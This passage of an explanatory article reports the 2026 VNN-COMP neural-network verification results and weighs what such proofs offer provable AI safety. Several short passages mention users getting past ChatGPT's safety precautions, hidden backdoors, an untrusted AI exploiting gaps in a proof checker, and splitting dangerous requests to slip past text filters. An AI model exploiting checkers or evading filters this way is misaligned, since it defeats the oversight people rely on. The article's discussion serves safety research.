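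Scaling also gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. The smallest regular benchmark has 12 instances and the largest has 1,080, so a correct verdict can be worth about 8.3 points in one and 0.09 in the other.

### The 2026 results

The table gives the results for the regular track.

| Tool | Score | UNSAT | SAT | Wrong, or counterexample missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
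| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
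| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94%. It was best or tied for best on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Its lead over Vibecheck was 65 points, and 39 of those came from a single benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, where it found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered as a baseline. It attacks the network to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and leaves the instance unsolved if neither proves the property. It never splits a problem into cases. Even so, it settled 1,551 instances, or 46%. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods have most of their advantage on true properties. SuperSimple also helps identify benchmarks that have become too easy, such as one on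 malware classification, where it settled 149 of 150 instances.

Vibecheck comes from Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University, who call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code from their instructions. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. The tool combines known techniques, including α-CROWN's adjustable slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they describe as "maybe new". It had no wrong verdicts. nnenum, a verifier that Bak's group has developed since at least 2020, came eleventh. Vibecheck's result suggests that writing a fast verifier no longer takes years of programming, though it doesn't show what a beginner could do with the same agent, since Bak is an expert on verification and one of the competition's general chairs.

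In 2025, α,β-CROWN finished ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Marabou's best placing was second, in 2023. It did not enter in 2025 or 2026.

### Who decides which verdict is right?

Nobody knows the correct answer to most instances in advance, so the organisers rely on counterexamples to check verdicts. When tools disagree, any tool that reports SAT must supply an input that violates the property. If the input is valid, every UNSAT verdict on that instance is wrong. But if no tool finds a counterexample, a false UNSAT verdict earns 10 points, the same as a correct one.

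VNN-COMP can accept an UNSAT verdict without a proof, as it has done for the tool SobolBox. SobolBox samples the network, searches for the highest and lowest outputs near the most promising samples, and reports UNSAT if these do not reach the forbidden set. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited SobolBox with 204 of them in 2026, and the tool tied for first place on two benchmarks.

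ACT's result on the vision-transformer benchmark is harder to judge. It reported UNSAT for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN did so for 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed the cases in which an attack found a counterexample, so there was little chance of catching a false UNSAT verdict. ACT had ten wrong results on other benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt its result here. If its verdicts on this benchmark are false, they lowered α,β-CROWN's score by 38.5 points.

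### Rounding and the tolerance dispute

Even a counterexample doesn't always settle whether a property holds, because rounding can make a network's output depend on the order of operations. In single precision, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on the same input. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another.

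One remedy is to accept a counterexample that narrowly fails to violate the property, but this can make a true property count as false. For example, the function $f(x) = |x|/2$ satisfies the property $f(x) > -10^{-7}$ because it is never negative. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, however, $x = 0$ passes as a counterexample, because its output of 0 is only $10^{-7}$ above the forbidden range. A tool that correctly proved the property would then lose 150 points.

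Kaulen and colleagues published the 2025 results with tolerances of zero and $10^{-6}$. At $10^{-6}$, SobolBox's wrong results rose from 55 to 437, CORA's from 2 to 20 and NNV's from 0 to 19, and NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place. No tool gained a counterexample, and the verdicts changed only where UNSAT answers went from right to wrong.

The 2026 rules separate whether a counterexample earns points from whether it refutes other tools' UNSAT verdicts. Its input must satisfy the input condition exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input with fixed versions of the software. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid and refutes any UNSAT verdict. If the output falls short of a violation by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the UNSAT verdicts of other tools stand.

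Two contradictory verdicts can therefore both earn full points. This seems to have happened at least once, on an extended benchmark about cruise control. The benchmark has 50 instances, but α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, 51 in total. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It keeps a correct proof from being penalized because of a near miss, but it doesn't determine which answer is right when the network runs on another machine.

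This difficulty arises because most verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step. VNN-LIB 2.0 makes this assumption explicit in the type a query gives its numbers. With the type `real`, as in the example above, the verifier may ignore rounding, and whoever writes the query accepts that the verdict might not hold for the running program. With a type such as `float32`, the query is about the rounded computation. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

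*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) goes further and argues that current network verifiers cannot rule out faults in the software that implements a network. It offers 912 test problems for tools that verify ordinary programs. The problems are written in plain C, and their networks have up to 170,000 parameters. The largest network in VNN-COMP has about 800 times as many.

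### What the wrong-result counts mean

The 2026 count of wrong results includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. The clearest example is Agate, which had 955 wrong results. Its developer, David Shriver, traces many of them to a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples. On the largest benchmark, 661 of Agate's answers were counted as wrong, but other tools found counterexamples to 662 properties, so nearly all of Agate's answers were probably right but lacked a valid counterexample.

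Of NeuralSAT's 94 wrong results, 86 were on that benchmark and 8 on SoundnessBench. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have gained 89 points and narrowly overtaken PyRAT for third place. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, which had only 5 wrong results in 2025 under zero tolerance, so the stricter check on inputs may explain much of the increase.

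Two benchmarks test verifiers on problems with known answers. One, SAT ReLU, consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, encoded as networks in much the same way as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright got all 100 right. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong results and CORA gave one.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, whose networks have deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual gradient-based attacks tend to miss. A tool that reports UNSAT because its attack failed will get these wrong. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39 and NeuralSAT 13. Both tests use small or simple networks, so a perfect result doesn't rule out bugs that appear only with other kinds of layer. The organisers still plan to explore using the known answers directly for scoring.

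### Proof certificates

Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring every tool to provide a proof certificate, a checkable record, for each UNSAT verdict. Each verdict could then be checked directly, whether or not another tool found a counterexample, and it would matter less who or what wrote the verifier.

The small network from the previous section shows how a certificate works. A counterexample needs $y \le -\tfrac14$. In the case $x \ge 0$, where $y = x/2$, add half of the inequality $-x \le 0$ to this:

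$$y - \tfrac{x}{2} \le -\tfrac14.$$

The left side is zero, so the inequality becomes $0 \le -\tfrac14$, which is impossible. In the case $x \le 0$, adding half of $x \le 0$ gives the same contradiction. The certificate consists of the split into two cases and the multipliers 1 and $\tfrac12$ in each case. Farkas' lemma, a result from linear algebra, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

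The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and does the arithmetic for each, without having to search for anything. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025) presents a checker built on this lemma. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that it is sound. That leaves much less to trust than a full verifier with thousands of lines of optimised code.

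The main drawback of certificates is their size, because they need an entry for every case the verifier closed, and β-CROWN can go through hundreds of thousands of cases for a single property. Checking them all in exact arithmetic also takes time. For tools like α,β-CROWN, the slopes and multipliers already contain the information a checker needs, but the checker would have to recompute the bounds in every branch, including the bounds on hidden neurons.

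Proof coverage is also limited, and not only in Marabou. The NeuralSAT team has published a method for generating and checking proofs, but VNN-COMP did not request proofs in 2026. Checking a proof in real arithmetic can catch bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but it does not account for rounding when the network runs.

### Tuning and complementary strengths

A tool with a high score may do less well on someone else's network, because teams see the benchmarks beforehand and may adjust their settings for each one. NNV's developers say they choose a method for each benchmark. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, does no tuning, according to its developers. The organisers list reducing tuning among their ideas for future editions.

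König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight verifiers from around 2022 with their default settings, as an ordinary user might run them. He checked local robustness on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images for each. On 2,500 instances with ReLU networks for small colour photographs, α,β-CROWN solved 1,828, while BaDNB, a less well-known tool, solved 2,332. On another 2,500 with ReLU networks for handwritten digits, α,β-CROWN solved 2,247 and BaDNB solved 1,188. Some instances went unsolved because a tool returned an error about an unsupported network, so the comparison measures ease of use as well as the algorithms.

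König also counted the instances that only one tool could settle. Among the five tools that ran on ordinary processors, Marabou settled 9,457 digit instances across nine perturbation sizes, far fewer than VeriNet's 15,800. A ranking by total score would not show that 784 of Marabou's were instances none of the other four could settle, the highest such count among the five. In another test, running two verifiers for half an hour each settled 963 instances, while the better of the two settled 915 in a full hour.

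There may be less reason to combine verifiers now. In 2026 α,β-CROWN left only 209 regular instances unsettled, so another verifier could add at most 6% to the total. On new networks, without a team to adjust the settings, another verifier could add much more.

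## What the proofs contribute to provable AI safety

Some researchers want powerful AI systems to come with a mathematical proof that they are safe. Verifiers already prove properties of neural networks, which is part of what this would require. But the properties in VNN-COMP are much narrower than what most people mean by safety.

### The proposal

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and that checking a proof takes little computation no matter who wrote it. They propose that powerful hardware should run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Secure devices would apply the same rule to physical actions. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, for example, neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones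 meant to spread the virus would operate without a proof of safety.

Neural network verification plays only a small part in this plan. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful software that people eventually deploy will "generally not be neural networks", because language models look too messy to verify. Networks would instead help discover algorithms, write code and find proofs. People would still decide on the specification, with help from AI.

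Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex. Their scheme has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
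- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

The guarantee may be either a proof that covers all inputs or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. If neither is available, it may be an estimate of such a bound that becomes reliable with enough computation.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't give this much confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of release. A developer could also hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

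Tools such as α,β-CROWN are verifiers in this sense, except that they don't produce the certificate. VNN-COMP's properties are simple specifications. Most of its benchmarks have no world model beyond the input set $X$, which describes the inputs that might occur.

If a verified system does cause harm, then the specification missed that harm, the world departed from the model, or the verdict was wrong. The probabilities therefore satisfy

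$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{specification misses it}) + P(\text{model wrong}) + P(\text{verdict wrong}).$$

A more reliable verifier reduces only the last term. A faster verifier reduces none of the terms, but it makes it possible to get a verdict on more systems.

### Can the harm be written as a property?

This was fairly easy for the aircraft networks, because the wrong advice is one of five outputs, but it is much harder for language. The closest benchmark in VNN-COMP is safeNLP, by Marco Casadio, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and colleagues, which has two small networks. One detects when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, since EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose what they are. The other deals with medical questions, where bad advice could hurt someone.

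Each network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns sentences into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and the networks take embeddings of 30 numbers as input. The researchers reworded each sentence in many ways, from misspellings to complete paraphrases, and took the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all the resulting embeddings. The property to verify is that the network gives the right answer for every point in the box. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 1,080 instances in 2026. The property held for 418 and failed for 662.

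The 662 failures may exaggerate the problem. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, but 60 embeddings are enough to fix its sides, and much of the box may therefore be far from any sentence a person could type. The 418 proofs cover any rewording whose embedding lands in the box, but a new rewording may land outside it. Where it lands depends on Sentence-BERT, which is not part of the proof. Even a perfect result would show only that the small network recognises the question. Proving that the chatbot then answers honestly would require a formal definition of an honest answer.

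Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to formalise. They point to existing theoretical definitions and suggest using several specifications at once or learning a distribution over specifications. But a learned specification can also be wrong, so learning doesn't remove the difficulty.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with properties that are easy to specify. One of their examples is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. This is a good target because it concerns only what happens inside the computer, though it doesn't rule out a thief logging in with a stolen password. Their virus example is far harder, because proving that a molecule is safe for humans would require a reliable mathematical model of human biology, which doesn't exist.

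### Can a verifier handle the system?

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in VNN-COMP is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, with time limits that averaged 20 minutes per property. Some of the properties allow changes to a single pixel, and others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Another benchmark has two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, and allows every input value to change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. There α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties and did not settle the other 77. The benchmark's proposers had removed the easiest properties, so these 200 are harder than a random sample.

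Transformers are difficult partly because their attention layers multiply activations by each other. A ReLU becomes linear once its side is known, but a product $qk$ of two varying numbers does not. If both lie between $-1$ and $1$, then $(1-q)(1-k) \ge 0$ and $(1+q)(1+k) \ge 0$, which gives two lower bounds:

$$qk \ge q + k - 1, \qquad qk \ge -q - k - 1.$$

The left one is exact at $q = k = 1$, but at $q = k = -1$ it gives $-3$, although the product is 1. The right one is exact at $q = k = -1$ and loose at $q = k = 1$.

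An earlier method always used the same one of the two bounds. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, CAV 2026) uses a weighted average of both, which is also a valid bound, and tunes the weights by gradient descent, much as α-CROWN tunes its slopes. The ten models tested classify the sentiment of reviews and have at most six layers. In each of 1,400 tasks, the verifier looks for the largest radius within which it can prove that changing one word's embedding leaves the classification the same. The new method's radius was up to 3.6 times the earlier method's in six-layer models, but there was little difference in one-layer models.

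These models are still far smaller than the ones people worry about. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, and GPT-3, from 2020, has about 1,400 times as many. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study GPT-2 and several somewhat larger models one layer at a time, because verifiers do not yet scale to a full model.

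The size of the input set is another obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{47}$ texts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a sound verifier that only observes a model's answers may have to try every text in the set. A verifier that uses the network's weights avoids this, but it needs a set with a simple structure, such as a box around one sentence, and such a box covers very little of what users might type.

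One response is to train networks to be easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen did this for six image classifiers and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each, with up to 1,000 seconds per property. The verifier could not decide 2,994 of the 60,000 properties. The table shows two of the classifiers, both trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. "Proved" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a proof of local robustness.

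| Network | Allowed change | Correct | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

At 8/255, few properties timed out. For at least 20% of the images, the network classifies the original correctly, but α,β-CROWN found a small change that makes the network misclassify it. A faster verifier wouldn't help with those images. For the wide network, however, timeouts could account for more than half of the gap between 85% and 60%.

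Training for verifiability also lowers accuracy. Ordinarily trained networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a developer would give up a great deal of accuracy for a guarantee at 8/255. That guarantee covers changes of up to about 3% of the brightness range, which most people would hardly notice.

### Is the model of the world right?

The benchmarks about control come closest to the full scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, because they include a world model. In the benchmark cersyve, each network combines a controller, the physics of the thing it controls and a function that marks out a set $S$ of safe states. If $F(x)$ is the state one step after $x$, the verifier has to prove that

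- every state in $S$ satisfies the safety constraint;
- if $x$ is in $S$, then $F(x)$ is in $S$ too.

A system that starts in $S$ therefore stays in $S$ at every later step. This is a much stronger result than local robustness around a few images. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT settled all 12 instances in 2026, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The tasks are small, with states described by two to six numbers.

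However, the proof is about $F$, which is a model of the real system. Another benchmark, on the stability of a simplified drone, uses a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's physics. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 of its 80 properties and refuted the rest. Applying such a proof to a real drone requires knowing how wrong the approximation can be. If the real state after one step is always within a distance $\eta$ of $F(x)$, it is enough to prove that $F(x)$ lies in $S$ and at least $\eta$ from its edge. A verifier can prove this, but $\eta$ itself has to come from measurements and from assumptions about wind, wear and whatever else the model leaves out.

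*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more radical objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". For most machines this seems a minor worry, since engineers still design safe bridges with Newton's laws. A world model is more likely to leave out something ordinary, such as how people will react. Dalrymple and colleagues argue against safety estimates based on test drives by noting that human drivers might drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them. This change in behavior would undermine a world model just as much.

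Their answer is that the world model should cover everything relevant to the specification and, where possible, allow more than can really happen, as a precaution. They also allow for several world models at once. Allowing more than can happen works for the drone, where a larger $\eta$ covers more kinds of error. It is harder when people are involved. A model that allows every possible human reaction would include some that lead to disaster whatever the AI does, so nothing could be proved safe.

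Aviation shows a more modest use of proofs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report in 2023 on formal methods for machine learning. Collins also contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP, with three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Tools check, among other properties, that the estimate stays stable when up to 16 sensor readings change by up to 40%, and that it moves in the expected direction when readings shift. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 instances, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The proofs can rule out some kinds of erratic behaviour, but none of the properties covers whether the estimate is correct for a real component, so evidence of accuracy has to come from data.

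### Can the verdict be trusted?

Tegmark and Omohundro's point that it doesn't matter who wrote a proof holds only if an independent checker verifies the proof. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proof certificates, and it has credited UNSAT verdicts that rest on sampling. The worst result in a competition is an unfair ranking, but in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal an untrusted AI might write the proof and could exploit any gap in the checker. Rounding on the chip that runs the network leaves a similar gap.

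This is still the easiest of the difficulties to address. Researchers have built a certificate checker and proved it sound, and a verifier can require a margin larger than the rounding error. The remaining obstacle is mostly the extra work these measures take. No comparable method exists for checking that a specification captures everything people care about.

### Proving less about large models

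Since nobody can verify a whole modern language model, some researchers have turned to targets that are easier to reach.

The developers of safeNLP suggest using small verified networks to filter the inputs to a larger system. The larger model then needs no proof, as long as every input passes through the filter. Control engineers use a similar device, called a shield, to override unsafe actions, and CAV's 2026 programme includes a paper on shields with probabilistic guarantees. A drone's shield can test actions against known physics, but a text filter has to judge meaning, and a user can split a dangerous request into parts that each look harmless.

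Several filters together may do better than one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at most once in $n$ cases, and fail independently, they both fail on the same case at most once in $n^2$ cases. But filters trained on similar data are unlikely to fail independently, and an attacker will look for inputs that get past both.

Another option is to bound the probability of failure instead of proving that failure is impossible. If $n$ random prompts produce no failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, because at a rate of $3/n$ the chance of seeing none is about $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. A million clean tests therefore give a bound of three in a million, which still allows up to 3,000 failures a day in a service that answers a billion prompts daily. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for rare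 failures and criticizes earlier estimates for having no guarantee of accuracy. The verifier NNV also has a probabilistic mode, which its developers say scales better to large networks. Such bounds may not hold for attackers' prompts, because attackers don't choose them at random.

A third approach starts from interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a network. Researchers often replace part of a language model with a simpler network whose neurons, called features, have readable labels. An auditor could then block a request if the "pathogen" feature is active. Ladner and Althoff show that rewording a sentence can change which features are active. In one example, a request about growing a pathogen activated features about workplace culture after a synonym swap. For GPT-2 and one common type of replacement, they compared the 20 strongest features before and after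 a change, and divided the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. Averaged over the layers, this ratio was 0.37 after replacing one word with a synonym and 0.13 after rewording the sentence.

They then used a verifier to prove a limit on how far the replacement can differ from the layer it replaces. Retraining one layer's replacement cut this limit by about 90%. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to stay the same when the text was reworded, partly because GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction in 21% of the tests that swapped one word for a synonym.

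To cover the whole model, Ladner and Althoff want to chain the layers together by proving that every possible output of one block lies within the set already verified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified set is still about five times too small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also works layer by layer and proves statements about attention in the first two layers of GPT-2 for five text samples. Results like these could show that an explanation is faithful to the model near a given text. That would help an auditor, but a faithful explanation doesn't make an unsafe model safe, and the features may omit the one that matters.

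That leaves Tegmark and Omohundro's own plan, in which AI writes ordinary code together with its proof. Having AI write the proofs looks much more realistic now than in 2023, when their evidence was a system from Meta that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in an existing library. In 2026 Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to write the proofs for their own paper in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Vibecheck shows that an AI agent can also write a competitive verifier under expert direction.

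Such progress helps most with software whose purpose is easy to specify, such as an operating system or an encryption protocol, and less with tasks nobody knows how to program by hand, such as translation or conversation. For those, Tegmark and Omohundro rely on AI-powered interpretability to turn what a network has learned into code. Ladner and Althoff's results suggest this is still far off, since even a replacement for one layer of GPT-2 doesn't yet match the original closely.
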